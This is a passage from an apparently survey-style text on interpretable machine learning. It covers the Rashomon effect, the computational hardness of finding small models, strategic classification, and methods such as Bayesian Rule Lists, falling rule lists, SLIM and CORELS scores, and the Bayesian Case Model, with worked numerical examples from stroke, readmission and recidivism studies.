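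The effect does occur with images. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 neural networks for each of several settings, on tables and images. They varied one source of chance at a time, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data. Equally accurate networks sometimes gave different answers for the same case. Others gave the same answer but seemed to rely on different features, though Apicella and colleagues had to infer this with post-hoc methods, which may be unreliable.

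They also found that a larger Rashomon set does not always mean more disagreement among its models. Varying the starting weights often produced smaller sets whose models disagreed more, while varying the order of the data produced larger sets whose models were fairly consistent. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how many applicants would get a different answer from another good model.

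When equally accurate models disagree, no explanation of the bank's model can tell a refused applicant why the bank chose it over one that would have accepted her. Credit scores may reflect similar disagreement. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of 500,000 records in which the scores from three major US credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points for 29 per cent of consumers. Guidotti and colleagues suspect hidden bias or arbitrariness, but the bureaus may also have held different records on the same people.

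Rival models can agree on which features matter most. Arslan and colleagues ranked features by how much the loss rose without them, first using only the best tree and then the best 10,000. The five most important features were largely the same on 19 of 29 data sets, but the full rankings agreed well on only five. When the best 100 trees were compared with the best 10,000, those numbers rose to 26 and 17. An analyst can therefore often trust a short list of important features, especially one based on many good trees, but the order further down is less reliable.

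### Pixels and concepts

In the loan example, the applicant knows what each feature means. An image classifier receives pixels, and the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing to a person. The same pixel may be part of a dog's ear in one photograph and part of the sky in the next. "Pixel 14,203 was bright" could therefore be a correct part of the reason for an answer without helping a person understand it.

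Someone has to translate the pixels into concepts such as "ear" or "snow", and the model may not have used anything that corresponds to them. Sometimes the translation works and exposes a fault. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies that recognised wolves solely by the snow in the background. In other cases there may be no concept to find. Guidotti and colleagues also report that researchers can change the label a network gives a picture by making alterations too small for people to see. Researchers have also made pictures that look like noise to people but that networks classify with 99.99 per cent confidence.

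In a linear model, many changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the model gives each a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Now suppose someone changes every pixel by 0.004, about one step on a normal screen, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. The score rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.004 = 4, which is enough to change the answer for any picture less than 4 points below the pass mark. Shapes and colours can't explain the new answer, because people see the same ones as before.

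### The search for the smallest model

People may want a short model, but the shortest accurate one can be hard to compute. In *MLIC*, Malioutov and Meel (2018) write the search as an optimisation problem in which the computer minimises |R| + λ|E|, where |R| is the number of conditions in a rule R and |E| is the number of cases it gets wrong. A larger λ favours accuracy over brevity. Malioutov and Meel note that essentially all exact versions of such problems are NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves them quickly on every possible input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

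Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved one of the oldest such results in 1976. Given a finite set of objects, a set of yes-or-no tests and a number w, the problem is to decide whether some decision tree built from those tests identifies every object, with at most w tests in total across all the objects. They showed that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

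The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which picks the question that looks best at each step and never reconsiders it. This can fail when features act together. Suppose borrowers default if exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Knowing either feature alone leaves the chance of default at 50 per cent, so a greedy algorithm scores a question about either one as useless. It may start with an irrelevant feature or stop, although a tree that asks about both features is always right. A person reading a large tree therefore cannot tell whether the problem needed so many questions or the algorithm missed a smaller tree.

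NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real data may be easier. MLIC handled data sets with tens of thousands of cases and hundreds of features, but training took 2,000 seconds on five of the nine data sets in its main comparison. On census data it reached 75.5 per cent accuracy in that time, while RIPPER, an older rule learner, reached 85.2 per cent in half a second. Newer programs do much better on trees. PRAXIS found the best tree for a collection of news articles in under three minutes, compared with more than 20 hours for an exact program. Its best tree matched the true optimum on every data set where Heile and colleagues could check, but unlike the exact program, PRAXIS cannot prove that its tree is optimal for a new data set.

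### Classifiers that people can game

A short, faithful explanation can create a new problem, because people can act on it. The 2014 workshop had asked whether a classifier stays accurate once the public knows its signals. Hardt, who co-organised the workshop, proposed a way to study this question with Megiddo and two other colleagues in *Strategic Classification* (2015). The paper starts from the finding that pupils do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school admits pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents have a reason to buy books they won't read, which changes the school's measure without changing how well the child will do.

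Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game between two players called Jury and Contestant:

1. Each person has features x, and a true classifier h gives the right answer for them, +1 for accept or −1 for reject.
2. Jury publishes a classifier f.
3. Contestant may change x to y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y for which f(y) − c(x, y) is largest. Call this choice Δ(x).
4. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x). In other words, the published classifier has to give the right answer for the original features after seeing only the altered ones.

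Contestant gains 2 by moving from −1 to +1, so Contestant changes the features only if that costs less than 2. The strategic maximum is the highest payoff Jury can get against such a Contestant, and it may be well below the accuracy Jury would have if nobody reacted. For example, if books were free, everyone could reach any cut-off, so the number of books would be useless as a signal.

Suppose the right pupils to admit are those who had at least 100 books at home, and each extra book costs 0.04. A family will buy up to 49 books, since 50 would cost exactly 2. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, every family that started with 51 books or more gets in. If the cut-off is 149, only families that started with at least 100 will reach it, so the school makes no mistakes. But families with between 100 and 148 books have to buy more to get the place they already deserved. "You needed 149 books"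 is a faithful explanation of the school's decision, even though 149 has no special bearing on how a child will do.

The main theorem generalises this solution. A cost function is separable if it has the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)} and people can always stay where they are at zero cost. For such functions, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns from labelled examples. With enough examples, it comes within ε of the strategic maximum with probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen ε and δ. It only needs to find the right cut-off on c₂, so it is fast even where the true classifier is hard to learn. In an experiment on spam from a Brazilian social network, the algorithm beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

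For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even closely approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no algorithm can always find even a local optimum in polynomial time unless P and PLS, two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

The answer to the workshop's question is therefore a qualified yes. A public classifier can stay fairly accurate if its designers know how hard it is for people to change each feature and if that difficulty follows a simple enough pattern. In the game, changing a feature never changes the right decision about a person, but someone who starts paying bills on time may really become a better borrower, and a bank would want to encourage that. Keeping the classifier secret is not a safe alternative, because details leak and outsiders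 can learn a good deal from its decisions.

### What a better method could remove

| Difficulty | Where it lies | What a better method could do |
|---|---|---|
| Features act together | Model | Limit the combinations, if the outcome does not depend on them |
| Correlated features allow rival reasons | Data | Show that the choice is open, but not settle it |
| Many models fit equally well | Data, and the class of models | List the models and find what they have in common |
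| Features do not match concepts | Model and audience | Train the model on concepts that people know |
| The smallest model is hard to find | Model | Find it quickly for much real data, but probably not for all |
| People game the classifier | Audience | Allow for gaming when its costs are known |

The difficulties in the data are the hardest to overcome, because a better algorithm would still learn from the same records. To choose between models A and B, the bank would need to know whether people who earn far more than their neighbours repay their loans. It could find out by lending to some of them, including people whom one of the models would refuse. A million more records of borrowers who earn about as much as their neighbours would hardly help.

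Even a good explanation can be limited by its audience. A better method can shorten the explanation for a reader with little time, but if the decision depended on 30 features, a short version has to leave most of them out.

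## Rule lists and point scores

Rule lists and scoring systems are short enough to read without a summary. Finding a short model that also predicts well is hard because there are too many candidates to try one by one. Methods differ mainly in how they search and what they can guarantee about the result.

### Survival on the Titanic

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, presented a method called Bayesian Rule Lists. Their first example estimates who survived the sinking of the Titanic:

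- If the passenger was male and adult, the chance of survival was 21 per cent.
- Otherwise, if the passenger travelled third class, it was 44 per cent.
- Otherwise, if the passenger travelled first class, it was 96 per cent.
- Otherwise, it was 88 per cent.

The first matching rule decides, so a man in first class had a 21 per cent chance of survival, not 96, and the figure for third class covers only women and children. A full reason therefore has to mention the earlier rules that did not apply. Letham and colleagues themselves leave these out when they write that a passenger was likely to die "because he or she was in the 3rd class".

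### How Bayesian Rule Lists works

The program first collects possible if-clauses, such as "diabetes and heart disease". This step, called mining, uses the FP-Growth algorithm to find every combination of features that enough people in the data share, up to a maximum number of conditions. The program then only has to choose some of these clauses and put them in order.

Next, the program gives every possible list a prior probability, which expresses a preference for some lists before it looks at the outcomes. For a list d with m rules before the final "otherwise", the prior is

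p(d) = p(m) × ∏ⱼ p(cⱼ) × p(aⱼ), with p(m) ∝ λᵐ / m! and p(cⱼ) ∝ η^cⱼ / cⱼ!

Here cⱼ is the number of conditions in rule j and aⱼ is its if-clause. The user sets λ to roughly the number of rules wanted and η to roughly the number of conditions wanted per rule. The last factor, p(aⱼ), gives every unused clause of the chosen size the same chance. With λ = 3, six-rule lists together get less than a quarter of the prior probability that three-rule lists get. With 2,200 clauses to choose from, there are about ten billion times as many six-rule lists as three-rule lists, so any particular six-rule list gets a tiny share of the prior probability.

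The likelihood then measures how well a list separates people with different outcomes. A rule captures everyone who meets its if-clause and none of the earlier ones. Suppose rule j captures sⱼ patients who had a stroke and nⱼ who did not, with j = 0 for the final "otherwise". If every risk between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the likelihood is

p(outcomes | d) = ∏ⱼ sⱼ! × nⱼ! / (sⱼ + nⱼ + 1)!

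If four of eight patients had a stroke, a list without any rules has a likelihood of 4! × 4! / 9! = 1/630. A rule that captures exactly the four stroke patients raises it to (4! × 0! / 5!)² = 1/25. A rule that captures two stroke patients and two others lowers it to (2! × 2! / 5!)² = 1/900, so a useless rule counts against a list even without the prior.

The same assumption gives the estimated risk for each rule. If a rule captures 40 patients of whom 30 had a stroke, the estimate is (30 + 1) / (40 + 2) = 31/42, or about 0.74, compared with an observed share of 0.75. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding two patients, one with a stroke and one without, so it changes the estimate more in small groups. Three strokes among four patients give 4/6, or about 0.67. The method also gives a range for each estimate. For the 40 patients, there is a 95 per cent probability that the risk lies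 between about 0.60 and 0.86.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a number proportional to the posterior probability, which is how probable the list is once the outcomes are known. The program cannot calculate this probability for every list, so it samples lists by moving between them at random, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step it proposes to move, add or remove a rule. It accepts a more probable list and sometimes a less probable one. For example, it accepts a list one-fifth as probable about one time in five. In the long run, it visits each list in proportion to the list's posterior probability.

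The program sometimes accepts a worse list, so unlike a greedy algorithm, it can recover from a bad early choice. Letham and colleagues tested this on finished games of noughts and crosses, where a player wins with any of eight lines of three. In every test, their list contained the eight winning lines and made no mistakes. Two greedy tree programs, C5.0 and CART, classified about 94 and 90 per cent of the boards correctly, although a decision tree can also get every board right.

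The program visits thousands of lists, but users normally want one. Letham and colleagues took the average length and average clause size of the visited lists, then chose the most probable list close to both. The most probable list overall may be much shorter than most of the visited lists, because the prior strongly favours short ones.

### The stroke study

The main application concerned atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Doctors estimated the stroke risk with the CHADS₂ score, which gives a patient 1 point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, being 75 or older, and diabetes, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or a similar event. The score's makers had calibrated it on 1,733 people.

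Letham and colleagues used insurance claims from 11.1 million people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. They found 12,586 patients who had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and a year of records both before and after it. Of these, 1,786 (14 per cent) had a stroke in the year after the diagnosis. The features were 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, plus age and sex. They mined the data for if-clauses and kept about 2,200, each using at most two features and true of at least a tenth of the patients.

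Letham and colleagues split the patients into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. One of the five resulting lists was:

| First line that applies | Risk of stroke within a year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
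| Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| Aged 70 or younger | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

The order of the rules matters a great deal. A 65-year-old who has had a mini-stroke is "aged 70 or younger", but her estimated risk is at least 23.8 per cent, not 4.6, because an earlier rule applies to her. The list also gives odd estimates for some patients. A 55-year-old who is paralysed on one side is too young for the first rule, and if none of the next four applies, the estimate is 4.6 per cent. That figure is an average over everyone aged 70 or younger not covered by an earlier rule, and probably few of them are paralysed.

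Letham and colleagues compared the models by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | AUC | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Rule Lists, one list | 0.756 | 21 |
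| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | None |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a later version with three more factors | 0.677 | None |
| CART and C5.0, greedy decision trees | 0.704 each | 13 and 3 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.05 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 303 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 699 |
| Bayesian Rule Lists, all sampled lists together | 0.775 | 21 |

The single list beat both medical scores and the greedy trees, and came within 0.02 of the random forest. The comparison with CHADS₂ somewhat favors the list, because Letham and colleagues trained and tested their lists on patients from the same database, whereas the score was developed on a different group of patients and was not refitted. The list's advantage might be smaller at a hospital elsewhere. Later treatment for an old stroke may also look like a new stroke in insurance claims, so the risks at the top of the list may be too high.

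The best result in the table came from averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists, but nobody can read that model. Letham and colleagues suggested predicting with all the lists and showing the user several of them as example explanations. The lists would then be post-hoc explanations, and any one of them might disagree with the average. Because of the Rashomon effect, a patient who sees a single list gets only one of several good reasons. Even so, the five lists from the five rounds of training shared many rules.

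Mining also limits which clauses can appear in the list. A condition that affects only 5 per cent of the patients cannot appear, however dangerous it is, and neither can a clause with three conditions. FP-Growth also produces no clauses with "not", such as "not diabetic", but the order of the rules partly makes up for their absence. For example, if borrowers default when exactly one of two features is present, the rules can be "if both, low risk; otherwise, if the first, high risk; otherwise, if the second, high risk; otherwise, low risk".

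### Falling rule lists

In the stroke list, the estimated risk rises slightly from the fourth line to the fifth and again at the end, so a doctor looking for the patients in most danger can't just start at the top and stop when time runs out. In *Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2014) required the risk to decrease from each line to the next.

They built this requirement into the model's formula. Number the lines from 0 at the top to L at the bottom, and let v be the odds of the outcome, meaning its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Then

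v_L = K and v_l = K × γ_l × γ_(l+1) × … × γ_(L−1), where K > 0 and every γ is at least 1.

Each step up the list multiplies the odds by at least 1, so the risk can't rise on the way down. For instance, if K is 0.05 and the two factors above it are 4 and 5, the odds from bottom to top are 0.05, 0.2 and 1, and the risks are about 5, 17 and 50 per cent.

To find a good list, Wang and Rudin used simulated annealing, another random search that sometimes accepts a worse list. Each of its 5,000 steps swaps two rules, or replaces, adds or removes one. With a US hospital, they applied it to 7,944 patients to predict who would be back within 30 days of leaving. Training on the whole data set took 88 seconds and produced this list:

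| First line that applies | Patients | Readmitted | Share of all readmissions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed sores and missed appointments | 770 | 33.25% | 34% |
| Poor prognosis and needs maximum care | 278 | 28.42% | 45% |
| Poor condition and missed appointments | 337 | 24.63% | 56% |
| Bed sores | 308 | 19.81% | 64% |
| Suicidal or violent thoughts and missed appointments | 291 | 18.21% | 71% |
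| Needs maximum care | 477 | 13.84% | 80% |
| Missed appointments | 1,127 | 6.00% | 89% |
| Mood problems | 1,325 | 4.45% | 96% |
| Everyone else | 3,031 | 0.88% | 100% |

The last column comes from multiplying the number of patients in each line by their readmission rate. Such a list suits triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, because the first three lines cover 17 per cent of the patients but 56 per cent of the readmissions. A hospital with few nurses for follow-up calls could call only the patients in those lines. The rates come from the patients used to build the list and would probably be somewhat less favourable for new patients.

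A falling list is less convenient for finding patients who are safe to send home, because they are in the last line, which a doctor reaches only after ruling out the other eight. The list also cannot begin with a feature that protects people, because everyone after that rule would have a higher risk.

The requirement reduces accuracy somewhat. On the readmission data, falling lists had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.79 for a random forest and 0.82 for logistic regression. The gap with logistic regression was wider on some public data sets, such as spam, where falling lists reached 0.91 and logistic regression 0.97. Falling lists did at least as well as CART on all the public data sets tested.

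### Scoring systems with whole-number points

A rule list uses only the first rule that matches. If a 78-year-old woman has high blood pressure, diabetes and a past mini-stroke, but none of the conditions in the stroke list's first two lines, the list puts her risk at 23.8 per cent. It would give the same figure if she didn't have diabetes. CHADS₂ adds points for her age and all three conditions, for a total of 5. A score can therefore reflect several moderate risks at once, but each factor adds the same number of points whatever other conditions the patient has.

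Experts usually design such scores by hand, which can go wrong. Letham and colleagues note that in a calibration study of CHA₂DS₂-VASc, patients with 7 points had an estimated stroke risk of 9.6 per cent and those with 8 points only 6.7 per cent. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, had a computer choose both the factors and the points. Their scoring system, the Supersparse Linear Integer Model or SLIM, is the solution to this problem:

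minimise (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ wᵀxᵢ ≤ 0] + C₀‖w‖₀ + ε‖w‖₁, for w in L.

- N is the number of training cases, and xᵢ holds the features of case i, preceded by a 1.
- yᵢ is the true class of case i, either +1 or −1.
- w holds the points for each feature, preceded by a constant that sets the cut-off. The total score is wᵀxᵢ, and the model predicts +1 if it is above 0.
- 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the first term is the share of errors.
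- ‖w‖₀ is the number of features with points other than 0, and C₀ is the penalty for each of them.
- ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the points with minus signs ignored, and ε is a tiny number.
- L is the set of allowed values, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10.

If the penalty C₀ is 0.01 per feature, the program includes another feature only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose that, among 1,000 cases, a score with five features makes 80 errors and one with three features makes 95. The totals are 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 and 0.095 + 0.03 = 0.125, so the program chooses the shorter score. The term with ε only breaks ties. If giving two features 1 point each or 2 points each would produce the same predictions, it makes the program choose 1 point each.

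On a data set of breast tumours, this produced a card with two features, each measured on a scale up to 10:

score = 4 × (cell size rating) + 2 × (bare nuclei rating), with a cut-off of 17.

The card's test error was 3.4 per cent. An invented patient with ratings of 3 and 4 scores 12 + 8 = 20, which is above the cut-off of 17. The published card labels tumours above the cut-off benign, but this label appears to be reversed, since high ratings in these data are typical of malignant tumours. The patient's tumour is therefore probably malignant. A reader who understands the ratings can notice this error on a two-line card, but would have little chance of finding it in a random forest.

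To find the best points, Ustun and Rudin turned the problem into an integer program, a set of linear constraints on whole-number variables that a standard solver can handle. Each case gets an error variable ψᵢ, which is either 0 or 1, and a constraint

Mᵢψᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ wᵀxᵢ,

where γ is a small margin, such as 0.1, and Mᵢ is a number large enough for the constraint to hold whenever ψᵢ = 1. With the cut-off subtracted, the invented patient's total is 20 − 17 = 3. If the tumour is malignant (+1), the right-hand side is 0.1 − 3 = −2.9 and ψᵢ can stay at 0. If it is benign (−1), the right-hand side is 3.1, which forces ψᵢ to be 1 and counts as an error.

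Users can add other demands to the same program as further constraints. A doctor can ask for at most ten features, require that high blood pressure never lowers the risk, or prevent the score from including both "male" and "female". A hospital that can treat only a quarter of its patients can require the score to select no more than that. The solver then finds the best score that meets all the demands, so the user doesn't have to keep adjusting settings and retraining until the result is acceptable.

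Counting errors exactly makes the search slow, so Ustun and Rudin also tried the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for the error count, and a method that keeps the individual cases out of the integer program. They trained a score on ten million simulated cases in 310 seconds. Given the same time, the version that counts errors did worse with 5,000 or more cases. But the simulated data had only five features, and each additional feature makes the search much harder.

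### Lists with a proof that none is better

Neither Bayesian Rule Lists nor the search for falling lists can show that a better list does not exist. CORELS can. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed this program to minimise the share of errors plus a penalty C for each rule. It uses branch and bound, a search that discards whole families of lists at once:

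1. The program takes the beginning of a list and counts the errors among the people it captures. Rules added later cannot undo these errors.
2. It adds the penalties for the rules so far. No list with this beginning can have a lower total.
3. If this total is no better than the best complete list found so far, it discards every list with this beginning.

Suppose C is 0.01 and the best list so far has a total of 0.35. If a beginning with three rules already misclassifies 33 per cent of all the people, every list that starts with it has a total of at least 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, so none can improve on the best list. When two beginnings contain the same clauses in a different order, CORELS also keeps only the more accurate one. When no beginnings are left to check, the best list found is provably optimal.

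Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on 6,907 people in Florida who had been scored by COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending. Mining turned 13 yes-or-no features into about 122 if-clauses, which can form about 25 billion lists of five rules. CORELS found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove it was the best. A typical list predicts a new charge within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS.

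The time depends heavily on the penalty, because a small one allows longer lists. For 29,595 police stops in New York, with 46 if-clauses for predicting whether officers would find a weapon, the averages were:

| Penalty per rule | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to finish the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
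| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

The proof applies to the training data, the chosen penalty and the mined clauses. It does not guarantee the best predictions for new people. Angelino and colleagues showed that mining can safely leave out rare clauses. Removing a rule lowers the penalty by C, so a rule in the best list must prevent errors on at least a share C of the people, and must therefore capture at least that many. If C is 0.005, a clause that applies to fewer than 0.5 per cent of people cannot be in the best list. The limits on conditions per clause and the preset age groups can still exclude a better list.

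### Faster and broader searches for rules

Later methods relax different parts of this set-up. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 method that penalises the total number of conditions, so a rule with five conditions adds a larger penalty than a rule with one. It also describes a 2025 method that generates new rules during training and so needs no mined set. Finding the best new rule at each step is NP-hard, so the method searches for good ones with a quick decision-tree search. It produces a weighted sum of rules, which is closer to a score than to a list.

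Large collections of trained decision trees can also supply rules. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports an exact algorithm that usually finds the best small model in such a collection within seconds to minutes. Two leading commercial solvers, Gurobi and MOSEK, failed to solve even the smallest test problem in three hours. For very large data sets, *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) proposes training rule lists on a random sample and bounds how far a list's accuracy on the sample can differ from its accuracy on all the data.

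Falling lists have been harder to optimise. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2018) replaced the Bayesian method with direct optimisation, but its search still picks rules at random. According to *Falling Trees*, neither method can guarantee the best list, and both produce only one list per run, so a doctor who dislikes it has to wait for another run. The *Falling Trees* program, GRAVITree, finds every near-optimal model in a broader class, where a list may branch but the risks must still fall along each path. The user sets a penalty for branching, which leads to plain lists when high and fuller trees when low. On average, the resulting models needed fewer questions to identify a high-risk case and predicted about as well as other methods or better.

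Heile and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version of PRAXIS, the fast program for finding near-optimal trees, finds every near-optimal list with one condition per rule, for a given set of features and maximum length. Exact searches can still run out of time or memory when they consider every possible cut-off for a number such as age. When Heile and colleagues tested ArborEnum with trees up to five questions deep, some runs reached the limit of 100 hours or 128 gigabytes of memory before finishing.

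Exact search may bring only a small gain in accuracy. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) points to a 2019 study by Hu and colleagues in which greedy models were often optimal or nearly so, and concludes that it will be hard for better search to beat simple greedy methods consistently. Greedy trees did clearly worse, however, on the noughts and crosses boards and the stroke data. Exact search is also useful when the greedy model is already the best, because only a proof can show that it is.

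### Newer scores

Most recent work on scores builds on RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's successor to SLIM, which estimates a probability as well as a class. It chooses whole-number points, up to a fixed size, to minimise the logistic loss plus a penalty for each feature used, as *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) describes. A total of 0 means a risk of 50 per cent, and a total of 2 means 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) explains that the points are restricted in this way because people add whole numbers more easily than fractions, and small numbers more easily than large ones. It also warns that the logistic loss is considerably harder for exact solvers to minimise than a squared error.

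FasterRisk, from 2022, gains speed by adjusting one coefficient at a time. The method in *Buffered AUC maximization* changes the objective to ranking patients correctly. It also limits the number of questions, counting several age brackets as one question about age.

*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) evaluates risk scores by the treatment decisions they lead to. Net benefit is the share of patients the score rightly selects for treatment, minus p / (1 − p) times the share it wrongly selects, where p is the risk at which a doctor would treat. If p is 10 per cent, nine needless treatments cancel out one useful one. At that threshold, a score that selects 80 of 1,000 patients rightly and 180 wrongly has a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.18/9 = 0.06. The method searches for the whole-number points with the highest net benefit at several values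 of p.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to build the scores. It criticises AutoScore, an earlier program, for totals that can grow too large to remember at a bedside. It also notes that RiskSLIM and FasterRisk need someone to turn measurements such as blood pressure into yes-or-no features first. The choice of cut-offs can therefore limit a score, just as mining limits a rule list.

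### Scores in hospitals and courts

Doctors have long relied on point scores. Letham and colleagues listed four as very widely used in 2015: CHADS₂ for strokes, TIMI for heart disease, CURB-65 for pneumonia and APACHE II for intensive care. Experts chose the features and points for all four at least partly by judgement. Their popularity shows that doctors will use a short score, but not that they will accept one designed by a computer. Ustun and Rudin built a tool for diagnosing sleep apnoea as a case study, and Wang and Rudin imagined doctors in poorer countries carrying falling rule lists on laminated cards.

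People can miscalculate even a short score. US courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a fully published score with nine factors, to judge the risk of releasing defendants. Angelino and colleagues report that officials miscalculated it in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit. They expect more such errors with COMPAS, which needs answers to over 130 questions, many of them impossible to verify. Their own rule lists for predicting reoffending use only a person's age, sex and number of earlier offences, and require no arithmetic.

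## Explaining groups of data by typical examples

A rule list or a score applies one general rule to everyone, but skilled people often decide by recalling a particular case. Experienced fire officers, for example, match a new situation to a typical one they know and take the action that usually works there. Psychologists call this recognition-primed decision making. Starting from this idea, Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) reasoned in *The Bayesian Case Model* that people would grasp a large set of data more easily through a few typical cases. They presented a model built on this reasoning at the main NIPS conference in December 2014.

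Computer scientists had long imitated the habit in case-based reasoning, where a program solves a new problem by looking up similar ones with known solutions. The nearest-neighbour method is a simple example. Kim, Rudin and Shah cite a study in which a similar case raised users' confidence in an answer more than a rule did, although confident users may still be wrong. But case-based reasoning needs solved cases and does not discover groups in unlabelled data. The main task of the Bayesian Case Model is to find such groups, which is called clustering. A bank could use the model to sort its borrowers into groups without knowing who repaid.

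### A prototype and the features that matter

The model describes each cluster by a prototype, a real observation from the data, and by the few features that matter for that cluster. In a collection of recipes, one cluster had "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as its important features. The other ingredients in the prototype could vary from one chili to the next. Kim, Rudin and Shah compare this to taking advice from someone who likes the same horror films as you, regardless of their taste in cartoons.

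An observation can also combine pieces of several clusters. For example, one viewer's list might include horror films that a typical horror fan would list, with the rest resembling the list of a typical action fan.

Like Bayesian Rule Lists, the model is a set of probabilities. It takes the form of a generative process, an imaginary procedure for producing data like the real data. There are N observations, P features and S clusters. For each cluster s:

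1. Pick one of the N observations at random as the prototype pₛ.
2. Mark each feature j as important with probability q. Write ωₛⱼ = 1 if it is important and 0 if not.
3. For each feature j, draw a set of probabilities φₛⱼ for its possible values. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Each value v has a weight in this draw, and values with larger weights tend to get larger probabilities.

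Then, for each observation i:

4. Draw the shares πᵢ in which the observation mixes the clusters, from another Dirichlet distribution with parameter α.
5. For each feature j, pick a cluster zᵢⱼ according to those shares, then pick the feature's value according to that cluster's probabilities.

The weights in the third step make the cluster copy its prototype. The rule is

g(v) = λ × (1 + c × 1[ωₛⱼ = 1 and pₛⱼ = v]),

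where λ and c are constants and the bracket equals 1 only if the feature is important and v is the prototype's own value. Kim, Rudin and Shah set λ = 1 and c = 50. For a feature with three possible values, this gives:

| | Prototype's value | Each other value |
|---|---|---|
| Important feature, weight | 51 | 1 |
| Important feature, expected probability | 51/53, or 0.96 | 1/53, or 0.02 |
| Unimportant feature, weight | 1 | 1 |
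| Unimportant feature, expected probability | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The expected probabilities are averages over many draws. When all three weights are 1, every way of dividing the probability among the three values is equally likely, and in three draws out of four a single value gets more than half. The members of a cluster may therefore agree on an "unimportant" feature too, since the label only means that the prototype does not determine the feature's value.

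### Finding the clusters by sampling

The real data come without clusters, prototypes or marked features, so the program has to infer the ones that probably produced them. It uses Gibbs sampling, which takes one unknown at a time, computes the probability of each possible value with everything else held fixed, and draws a new value according to those probabilities. The version here is "collapsed", which means the formulas already average over φ and π, so only the cluster assignments z, the important features ω and the prototypes p remain to be sampled.

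The probability of assigning a feature of one observation to cluster s is proportional to

(α/S + n₁) × (g + n₂) / (G + n₃).

Here n₁ is the number of the observation's other features already in cluster s, n₂ is the number of times the cluster already has this value for this feature, and n₃ is the number of times it has any value for that feature. The weight g comes from the copying rule, and G is the sum of the weights for all the values.

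Kim, Rudin and Shah illustrate the model with drawings of smiley faces, which makes the formula easy to try out. Suppose a green face has five features, and the program is about to reassign its colour. Three of the other four features are in cluster A and one is in cluster B, and α/S is 0.1. Colour is important in A, whose prototype is green, and 18 of the 20 colours already there are green. Colour is unimportant in B, where 5 of 20 are green. The two results are

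- A: 3.1 × (51 + 18) / (53 + 20) = 2.93
- B: 1.1 × (1 + 5) / (3 + 20) = 0.29

The program therefore assigns the colour to A with a probability of 2.93/3.22, or 91 per cent.

It uses a similar comparison to determine whether a feature is important. If q is 0.5 and the 20 colours in A are 18 green, one orange and one blue, the odds are about 9 to 1 that colour is important there. If they were 5 green, 8 orange and 7 blue, the odds would be hundreds of millions to one against.

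### Digits and newsgroups

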